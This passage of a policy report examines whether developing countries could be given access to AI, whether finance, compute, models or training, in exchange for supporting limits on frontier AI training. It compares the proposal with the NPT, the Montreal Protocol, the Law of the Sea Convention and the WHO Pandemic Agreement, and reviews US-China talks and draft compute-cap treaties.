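The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supply chains for chips and AI. The UAE and Singapore belong to it, and India joined in February 2026. Kazakhstan joined in June and became a founding member of WAICO a month later, and neither group's rules forbid belonging to both.

According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries could be excluded from the coalition if they also join a competing Chinese system. When she wrote, the warning was still a draft and there was no procedure for expelling anyone. If the United States adopts it, Kazakhstan may have to choose, and governments still considering WAICO would have to weigh Chinese courses against American chips. Chinese commentary already presents the subject as a choice between two camps, though many countries would rather use both. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation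 Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises it as a contrast between an open, inclusive approach led by China and an American one built on export controls.

### India's summit, BRICS, development funds and companies

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. The Charter is voluntary and doesn't oblige anyone to supply chips, models or money. The summit also produced a shared collection of AI uses that other countries could copy, which helps governments decide what to build but doesn't give them the means to build it.

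India is in a stronger position than most because it can supply some of its own needs. It subsidises computing time for Indian developers, who pay less than a dollar an hour per chip. A treaty that offered basic shared computing would therefore give India something it has already arranged for itself.

BRICS leaders agreed on more practical projects at their Delhi summit on 12 September 2026. Sytnik lists a training platform called BRICS Connect, a network of business incubators, an innovation fund and a research repository. The leaders welcomed China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO, China's AI organisation, and Sytnik found no common position on WAICO within the group. Countries such as India and the UAE can use the projects to cooperate with China without joining WAICO.

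Development money for AI is also available outside the UN, though most of it is at an early stage. Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, started with $400 million in commitments for public-interest AI. Few other initiatives have a specific amount and identifiable backers, and African governments still had to raise their $60 billion. Development banks can lend for data centres and power lines, but a loan is a poor substitute for a grant in a country already struggling with debt.

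Companies have offered help of their own:

- In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion project in Kenya, with a data centre powered by geothermal energy.
- In 2025 OpenAI gave users in India a year's free use of one of its paid plans.
- In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million in money and technology for AI in African clinics, starting in Rwanda, with the aim of reaching 1,000 clinics by 2028.

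The clinics project would fund something a health ministry wants, whereas a free year in a large market is mainly a way to win customers. Neither company asked the host government to accept limits on AI or gave the government a right to continued service.

### How the offers compare with the demands

The table separates what users can obtain now from what governments and companies have announced.

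| Demand | Available now | Announced or approved | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Ordinary development loans; some foundation money | American loans and guarantees; a BRICS fund; the $60 billion African fund | Borrowers repay, and American credit supports American exports |
| Compute | Commercial cloud services; chips for those who can pay and, where necessary, get a licence | Up to 35,000 advanced chips each for two Gulf companies; Chinese centres with regional blocs | The supplier sets the price and conditions |
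| Models | Open models, many of them Chinese; closed models by subscription | Wider access under India's Charter | Users need their own compute or must rent it |
| Technology transfer | Open models and code | Joint research through WAICO; a BRICS research repository | The owner decides what to share |
| Training | Company and UN courses | 5,000 Chinese places; the American Tech Corps | Courses may favour the supplier's products |
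| Voice | UN and summit meetings | A vote for each member on WAICO's council | None has power over American developers |

Suppliers have met the demand for models more fully than any other. They fall furthest short on finance, because most of the large sums are loans, commercial investment or promises. They also transfer less technology than it appears, since a country can use and modify open models but doesn't learn from them how to make chips or train a comparable model. The offers also do little for electricity, which nearly everything else in the table depends on.

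### What this does to a treaty's bargaining power

A treaty is worth only what it adds to what a government could get anyway. In the earlier example, an equal share of a $3 billion fund came to about $17 million a year for each of the least developed countries. If courses, free models and company projects already met $10 million worth of the same needs, the treaty would add $7 million, and the government should accept limits only if it expected them to cost less than that. These figures are invented, but each new offer of this kind makes a treaty package less attractive.

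This applies only where the offers overlap. A second introductory course for the same officials is worth little, but a grant for a reliable power supply keeps its full value because neither China's courses nor free models provide electricity. Negotiators seeking support for limits on frontier AI would do better to offer what China and the United States don't.

The effect of these offers also differs between countries. Lesotho has joined WAICO and can download open models, but it would give up so little by accepting frontier limits that even a modest package might be enough to win its agreement. The UAE already has access to American chips on terms it could accept, so a promise of chips would add little unless it provided more of them or more secure access. India has its own subsidised computing, belongs to Pax Silica and works with China through BRICS, so a standard package would offer it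 almost nothing.

Open models also make it harder to reserve access for countries that accept limits. Treaty members could withhold computing time from a government that refused to join, but they could not withhold a model that anyone can download. The United States could not solve this alone, because Chinese companies can release open models regardless of US policy. Access to today's open models is therefore a poor reward for joining. Access to future models might be a better one, particularly if Chinese developers stop releasing their best systems, as any developer can at any time.

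Rival suppliers also give governments a reason to delay signing a treaty. Signing early means accepting limits in return for the package then on offer, and a country that waits may get a better one from Washington or Beijing. Kazakhstan joined two rival groups within about a month, apparently without giving up anything. As long as countries can do that, a treaty that requires concessions will look like a worse deal.

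### Would a treaty be more reliable?

Current offers can end quickly. The Biden administration's chip framework lasted four months, less time than it takes to build a data centre. A change of government can end a loan programme, and a company can end free access after a trial year. Users of open models keep their copies, but these gradually become less useful, and users have no right to the next version.

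The offers also leave some countries out. Iran and Cuba cannot expect American chips. Haiti can expect little from China because it recognises Taiwan, and it is not an attractive customer for an American package either. China and the United States compete hardest for countries with minerals, markets, energy or influence, and a small, poor state may have none of these.

A treaty could deal with some of this by making every member eligible on published terms, requiring notice before a supplier cuts anyone off, and letting an independent body decide whether a member has broken the rules. It could also pay for equipment from more than one country, so that a ministry could change supplier without starting again. Those guarantees would be valuable, especially to a government that has already built hospital or tax systems around a foreign model.

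But a treaty guarantees only what its text requires. Under WAICO's founding agreement, which is a treaty, members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. A government that lost access to a Chinese system could complain to the council, but would then depend on China's goodwill. A treaty on frontier limits would have to give members an enforceable right to access. It would also have to deal with the companies that own most of the technology, because a government cannot promise access to technology it does not control without buying it or passing a law.

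The guarantee would be worth most to countries that neither China nor the United States is courting. Haiti, for example, would gain more from it than the UAE, which can negotiate for itself. But the UAE's consent would be harder to replace because of its data centres.

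## How have earlier treaties traded access for restraint?

Of four treaties that tried such a trade, only the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer clearly achieved both access and restraint. Developing countries gave up ozone-depleting chemicals and received money to replace them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept most states from building nuclear weapons, but many of them think the nuclear powers never kept their side of the deal. The Law of the Sea Convention promised developing countries seabed mining technology, and most industrialised states stayed out until negotiators removed the promise. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Agreement still lacks the annex that would put its exchange into effect.

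None of these treaties is an exact model for limits on frontier AI, which would fall mainly on the United States and China. The Law of the Sea Convention is the closest in that respect, because its limits on seabed mining would have fallen on the few countries able to mine the seabed.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows states that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 to keep their arsenals. These states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty bars all other members from having nuclear weapons.

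The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, places its main new restraint on states without nuclear weapons. Under Article II, they promise not to make or acquire such weapons, and under Article III they accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. The five nuclear powers promise not to pass their weapons on or help others build them, but they gave up little by this because they did not want more rivals.

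Those states received two promises in return. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Neither article sets an amount or a deadline, while the ban in Article II applies in full from the day a state joins.

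Article V was more exact, promising the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. Such explosions were then a fashionable idea for digging canals and harbours, but they proved impractical, and the promise became worthless. A precisely defined benefit can still be a bad one if it depends on a technology that nobody yet understands.

Countries have largely relied on goodwill to receive peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pays for most inspections from its regular budget, to which all its members must contribute, but its fund for technical help relies on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have long asked for that help to be "sufficient, assured and predictable", much as the G77 asked for predictable support in the Compact talks. The IAEA also helps members that never joined the NPT, such as Pakistan, so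 the help gives them no reason to join.

The longest dispute over access concerns uranium enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Iran and many other developing countries read Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as protecting their right to enrich uranium under inspection. Supplier states have still restricted sales of the equipment, and developing countries have often called such controls discriminatory.

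The record on disarmament is also disputed. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but mostly because of American and Soviet (later Russian) decisions around the end of the Cold War. All five nuclear powers still have arsenals, and China's is growing. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration with Article VI, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

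States without nuclear weapons had their best opportunity to press for more in 1995. Article X required the parties to decide by majority, after 25 years, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed time. They extended it indefinitely in return for a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The zone does not exist, and because the treaty is now permanent, the parties can no longer withhold an extension to press for it.

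Most states have kept to the limits in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But access to nuclear technology may not be the main reason other states held back. Many gained from their neighbours' promises not to build a bomb, and several of those most able to build one, including Japan and West Germany, were under American protection.

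India's history shows that the penalty for staying out of a treaty, in this case the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), can be lifted. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier states tightened their rules in response, but in 2008 they gave India an exemption that allowed civilian nuclear trade without NPT membership, mainly because the United States wanted closer relations.

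Under the NPT, the states that already had nuclear weapons kept them. Limits on frontier AI would instead require the leading AI states to restrain their own companies, while most developing countries would have nothing comparable to give up. An AI agreement that let the leaders continue and stopped everyone else would look more like the NPT.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required both rich and poor countries to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but on different schedules. These chemicals were common in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers. Rich countries used most of them and had to cut back first.

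Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. This is a clear example of differentiated obligations, meaning treaty duties that vary with a state's capability or level of development. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries still had to do so by 2010.

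The grace period was not enough to bring in China and India at first. Both expected to sell many more refrigerators, and if they had expanded their production of CFCs, they could have cancelled out much of other countries' cuts. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

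The London amendments also addressed two complaints that the G77 would make about AI more than thirty years later. They called for technology transfer "under fair and most favourable conditions" and acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A country that receives too little can notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case. Patent owners could still charge high prices, as Indian companies found when they tried to buy the technology for substitutes.

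#### The Multilateral Fund

Richer parties contribute to the Multilateral Fund according to the UN scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income. The parties agree on a new total every three years. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects, so neither side can control the money alone.

By 2025 countries had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The pledges average about $150 million a year since 1991. By then the Fund had approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and recipients had completed 86 percent of them.

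The amounts have grown as the task has expanded to include hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2023 the parties agreed on just under $1 billion for three years, the largest sum so far, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. For 2027–2029, an expert panel's estimates ranged from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to the draft report of a July 2026 meeting by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Governments were due to negotiate the amount in November 2026, according to IISD.

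The money goes mainly to countries with more to phase out. Countries that used only small quantities received about $350 million in approved funding, compared with $3.71 billion for the rest. Dividing the money this way makes sense for a fund that pays for restraint, but it would do little for a country whose main problem is poverty.

#### Trade measures and results

Countries outside the Protocol faced growing trade restrictions. The Protocol banned its parties from importing CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. The restrictions later covered products such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt if it showed it was complying anyway, so the parties could defend the restrictions as a way to protect the ozone layer rather than as punishment. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992.

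By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. The grace period made joining easier, the Fund paid for compliance, and the trade rules made staying out less attractive as more countries joined. It also helped that a few large chemical companies made most CFCs and expected to sell substitutes.

Developing countries have phased out CFCs, halons and three other chemicals, by the Fund's account, and expect to eliminate the next group by 2030. In 2018, however, scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the breach by measuring the air, without access to any factory.

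The Fund paid developing countries for restraint in their own factories. In an AI trade, most recipients would get help for supporting limits on American and Chinese companies, so there would be no natural way to calculate what each country was owed. CFC users could also switch to another chemical, whereas a company that stopped training more capable AI systems might have no equivalent product to sell.

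### Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention

In the 1970s, companies from a few industrialised countries hoped to mine nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep seabed. Developing countries feared that those companies would take the best sites before anyone else could compete. Countries that mined the same metals on land, some of them developing countries, feared that seabed mining would lower prices.

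The G77's answer was Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982. It declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the "common heritage of mankind" and put it under an International Seabed Authority. A company that applied to mine had to identify two areas of similar value, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise.

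The restraint applied to the countries and companies able to mine. The Authority could cap their output using a formula linked to growth in world demand for nickel. If the Enterprise couldn't buy suitable technology on the open market, miners had to make theirs available to it on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". They had the same duty towards a developing country that planned to mine a reserved site. Governments that joined had to finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees.

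These were among the firmest promises of technology that developing countries have obtained in a treaty text, and much firmer than anything in the 2024 AI resolutions. But most of the technology and money would have to come from countries that disliked the terms.

The Reagan administration rejected the Convention, objecting to the technology-transfer duty, the production limits, the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council, and a rule that could have let other states amend the mining system without American consent. The United States voted against the Convention in April 1982, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, while 130 states voted in favour. Britain and West Germany abstained and then declined to sign.

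The G77 therefore won the vote but did not get the technology. The United States lost little by staying out of the Convention. It had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 and made arrangements with other industrialised states to avoid conflicting claims. It also treated the Convention's navigation rules, which its navy wanted, as customary law that applied even to non-members.

In November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it would enter into force a year later. Nearly all sixty came from developing countries, which might have to run the Authority without the countries that had the mining companies and most of the money. Commercial mining had not begun, metal prices had been low for years, and the promised benefits were still theoretical.

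In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It cancelled the duty to transfer technology, the production limits and the obligation to finance the Enterprise. Developing countries would have to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask miners and their governments to cooperate, still on commercial terms. The United States got its guaranteed seat, which it could take up if it joined.

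The concessions of 1994 persuaded most industrialised countries to join the Convention. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and the European Community did so within about four years. The United States, which had objected most strongly, signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under the 1980 American law, including for areas beyond national waters.

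The G77 had a better claim to the deep seabed than it would have to AI. No state owned the seabed, and there was a reasonable argument that all should share it, whereas American data centres are on land where American law applies.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

In the pandemic talks, richer countries want developing countries to share samples and genetic sequences of new viruses. Laboratories need these to develop tests and vaccines, and an outbreak may begin anywhere.

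In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO, objecting that companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a WHO framework in 2011 under which companies that receive pandemic flu viruses sign contracts to provide vaccines or other benefits. The Pandemic Agreement would extend the idea to other diseases.

#### What each side would give

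Under Article 12, countries would share samples and sequences quickly, and manufacturers would share the resulting products. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production as it is made. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production and offer the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). A company making 50 million doses a week would donate at least 5 million and aim to offer another 5 million at affordable prices.

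A fixed share of production was a key request of developing countries, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). It is a much clearer benefit than "the fullest possible exchange". Timing also matters, because in the COVID-19 pandemic many poor countries waited until richer ones had bought what they wanted. However, the 20 percent share would apply only during a pandemic emergency, and companies would keep control of most of their output.

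Developing countries got less on technology transfer, the last subject that negotiators settled. The agreement provides for transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote in the resolution published by WHO (2025) defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". The G77 called much the same combination of consent and mutually agreed terms unacceptable in the Compact's zero draft. Under Article 12, the annex may include licences to manufacturers in developing countries but does not have to.

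#### Why the annex is late

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 and left the details of the exchange to an annex. Governments can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must ratify it before it enters into force (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). Article 12 requires all parts of the exchange to start together, so that countries do not have to hand over samples before companies have agreed to share vaccines.

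Negotiators missed the original deadline of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that, at that point, developed countries wanted fast and, in some versions, anonymous access, and resisted making everyone who received material sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries feared that they would hand over their data with no guarantee of vaccines.

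*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two models now proposed. Under the Africa Group's model, countries would keep control of the samples and raw data they provide, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union (EU) would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several ways to get access. It argues that heavy obligations from the first stage of research would burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system.

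Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes standard contracts and dislikes a "transactional approach", but Buder writes that both models include legally binding contracts. The dispute therefore seems to be mainly about who must sign, when, and how much the annex should settle in advance. In September, Indonesia answered the complaint about a transactional approach by saying it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

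Developing countries have been unusually specific. More than 80 states put forward draft contracts in December 2025, according to Buder, whereas the G77's statements on AI have been general. This suggests that a large group can agree on exact terms when it has something definite to exchange. China belongs to the Group for Equity, one of the groups demanding binding contracts, even though its own vaccine companies might have to sign them.

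Their leverage may be shrinking, because a company may no longer need the original sample of a virus once someone has published its genetic sequence. Pakistan, speaking for governments in the eastern Mediterranean, rejected this argument in November 2026, saying that finding a sequence somewhere was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is true, but a company in a hurry may settle for the published sequence.

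The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. Negotiators reported significant progress and plan three more sessions from January to March, aiming to finish by May 2027 (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, announced its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025 and left the negotiations, so even a completed annex may not cover some of the production developing countries most want.

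Vaccine makers would give up part of their output for a limited time, but they could still develop any vaccine they liked. Frontier limits might stop an AI company from making a product at all. AI developers also don't depend on any single developing country as vaccine researchers may depend on the country where an outbreak begins. Developing countries supply data and workers, but a company can often find substitutes for both.

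### What made the exchanges hold?

Four conditions help to explain the different results. The table shows how far each treaty met them.

| Treaty | Defined benefit | Assured funding | Something recipients could withhold | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | No amount or deadline for peaceful technology or disarmament | Mostly voluntary for technical help | Their own restraint; until 1995, a permanent extension | Harder access to nuclear supplies, but India got an exemption |
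| Montreal Protocol | Agreed extra costs of compliance | Assessed contributions, renewed every three years | Cuts in their own use of the chemicals | Trade restrictions, which grew with membership |
| Law of the Sea, Part XI (1982) | Technology, reserved sites and finance for a first mine | Only if industrialised states joined | International recognition of mining claims | Low for the United States |
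| Pandemic Agreement | A target of 20 percent of production, at least half of it donated | Would depend on contracts not yet agreed | Samples and data, though published sequences weaken this | Unclear until the annex exists |

Only the Montreal Protocol met all four conditions. The chemicals it restricted also had cheap substitutes and few producers, and scientists could measure the danger, so the conditions don't fully explain its success. Four treaties are too few to separate these causes.

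Defining a benefit precisely was not enough to secure agreement. Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention detailed what miners owed, which gave the Reagan administration specific clauses to reject. The NPT's vague promises were easier for the nuclear powers to accept, and the treaty has lasted for more than half a century, but those promises caused decades of resentment. Clear terms work better when the countries that have to pay are already part of the negotiations, as they were when the Montreal Protocol was amended in London in 1990.

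What the recipients could withhold seems to have mattered more. China and India could have damaged the ozone layer by carrying on as before, which gave other countries a practical reason to pay them. Indonesia could withhold virus samples that laboratories wanted. In the seabed talks, by contrast, developing countries could refuse to recognise an American company's claim, but the company could still go ahead under American law.

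How much a country loses by staying out of a treaty depends on which other countries stay out. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked against countries that wanted to sell refrigerators to its members, which included the largest markets from the beginning. A group of poor countries could not have put the same pressure on the United States. Exemptions also weaken the pressure, as when nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade restrictions.

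Funding has to last as long as the restraint. The Multilateral Fund's three-year cycle lets donors check results and lets developing countries ask for more before they take on further cuts. States without nuclear weapons gave up a similar opportunity in 1995, when they made their own restraint permanent while the promises made to them on disarmament and technology stayed open-ended.

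## Could access be traded for acceptance of limits that fall mainly on frontier AI states?

Access to AI could help persuade developing countries to join an agreement on frontier limits, but it is unlikely to persuade the United States or China to accept those limits. Neither government has agreed to a cap on training, and President Trump rejected global AI rules in November 2026. If the two governments did accept limits, it would probably be because they feared the technology or each other. They could then offer other countries access in return for help with enforcement.

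### What each side would give and get

The United States and China would have to restrain their own companies, give up the profits and the military and scientific advantages of more capable systems, let outsiders check their data centres, and pay for most of the access that developing countries want. In return, each would get some protection from dangerous systems, including its own, and evidence that its rival had also stopped developing more capable ones. Either could instead continue development, regulate at home or rely on export controls.

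Other states would have to keep developers from moving a banned training run to their territory, let inspectors check large groups of chips, and wait longer for better AI. The wait is the main drawback for a country like Lesotho, which might get a good medical model years later than it otherwise would. It would gain the access package and some protection from accidents abroad that it cannot prevent. It could instead stay out and keep using what China and American companies already offer. A country with large data centres would profit more from staying out, because it could rent them to developers who are not allowed to train at home.

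The longer the limits have to last, the more the help of other states is worth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. On those figures, the two powers could start a pause on their own, but they would need nearly all other states to make it last ten years.

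The trade would also be unusual because the countries that cut back most would pay most. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poorer ones to cut back on ozone-depleting chemicals.

### What the United States and China say now

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He said AI was almost entirely positive but had some dangers that needed care. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) gives a similar account.

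Xi Jinping told Trump the same day that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had called for the UN to play the central role in AI governance. He also described talks with Washington as an "important pathway", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. None of these remarks commits China to a limit on training. China gives up little by supporting the UN, because Assembly resolutions do not bind it.

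In May 2026, the US and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

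After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" would need official confirmation before anyone could rely on it. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump and his officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)), so the name doesn't mean the talks are about banning superintelligence.

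Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to agree on a way to notify each other of incidents, not on comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

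Both powers seem most likely to agree to keep the most capable models away from criminals and terrorists. This would mainly restrict who can obtain AI, so it could limit the access developing countries want without slowing training in either country.

### Washington already exchanges chips for help with enforcement

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all members of the G77. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. For other applicants, officials will consider how well the destination country enforces its own export controls and whether it cooperates with American enforcement (Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*).

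The rule also covers rented computing. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could previously rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. The rule now requires a licence before a data centre anywhere gives companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this threshold applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, and that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

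This trades access for enforcement, but the United States accepts no limit on its own companies. It is also an easier alternative to a treaty. The Biden administration's abandoned chip framework was a broader version. Under it, destinations that accepted safety and security conditions would have received the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

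### What have researchers proposed?

Published proposals usually describe the limits in more detail than the benefits. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and monitor those that use more than 10²². It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. To attract other countries, they suggest offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions where "stronger incentives" prove necessary. They give no figure for the benefits in the main text.

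An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), obliges members to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing benefits globally. This obligation would give developing countries the same trouble as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, because nobody could show that a government had broken it.

Other proposals are more concerned with why countries would join:

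- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, a joint body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves poorly.
- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews two incentives, a shared research laboratory and a share of AI resources. It also describes a certification scheme in which members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.
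- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asks how to encourage states to take part in a system that would detect secret training runs.
- *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms and data across borders, and AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the benefits. It sorts them into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Governments could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. The paper also warns that sharing technology with a country close behind the leaders could encourage it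 to race by improving its chance of winning. That risk hardly applies to countries without frontier ambitions, such as Lesotho.

### Which demands are compatible with frontier limits?

The table tests eight demands against a ceiling on the size of training runs.

| Demand | Who controls it | Would supplying it weaken the ceiling? | Can it be conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Donor governments, development banks, foundations | Little, if recipients report large chip purchases | Yes, in instalments |
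| Compute | Chip makers, cloud companies, exporting governments | Depends on scale and supervision | Cloud time at any moment; chips only until delivery |
| Hosted model access | The company running the model | Little, though users could misuse the model | Yes, user by user |
| Open model weights | The developer, until release | Yes, for the most capable models | Only before release |
| Technology transfer | Mostly companies | Yes, for advanced training methods; little for applications | Only before transfer |
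| Fewer export restrictions | Mainly the United States and its chipmaking partners | Yes, unless inspections replace them | Yes, through licences |
| Policy space | Each government | Only if it includes a right to host any training run | No, governments already have it |
| Voice | The members of the agreement | No, though vetoes could delay changes | Yes, inside a new body |

Money is the best thing to offer in this trade. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value cash more than an equivalent gift of AI, because they can spend it on whatever they need most. But a government could also spend it on chips, so the agreement would have to track large clusters no matter who paid for them. Annual instalments would give a recipient a reason to keep allowing inspections, at least until the last payment.

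Hosted access means that users send requests to a model that stays on its developer's machines. The developer keeps more control than with any other form of access, because it can refuse a dangerous request or close an account. Price is one obstacle, though a fund could subsidise subscriptions. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in January 2025 a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person in a low-income country. OpenAI also did not serve Iran, Syria or Venezuela at the time, so a promise of access for every member would require changes in American policy as well as money.

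Hosted access suits inspectors best but does the least to meet the demand for technological autonomy, because a ministry that depends on a foreign company's server has little control over its own service. With downloadable models, or open weights, the country controls its copy, but inspectors cannot recall it. A reasonable compromise would be to release weights after a delay and a set of tests, so that developing countries eventually control their own copies of older models and use newer ones through hosted access.

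That compromise works only while the available models are reasonably safe. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, controls on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to supervise ordinary use. A ceiling agreed early would therefore leave more room for open models than one agreed after a dangerous system existed.

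Only some kinds of technology transfer would threaten a ceiling on training. A hospital can learn to use an image-reading system without weakening the ceiling, but a laboratory that learns to get more capability from each chip could build a more capable model while staying under it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more capable general AI while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors might check medium-sized training runs against a list of approved methods. Members could receive documentation and instruction for everything on that list, so it would serve technology transfer as well as enforcement.

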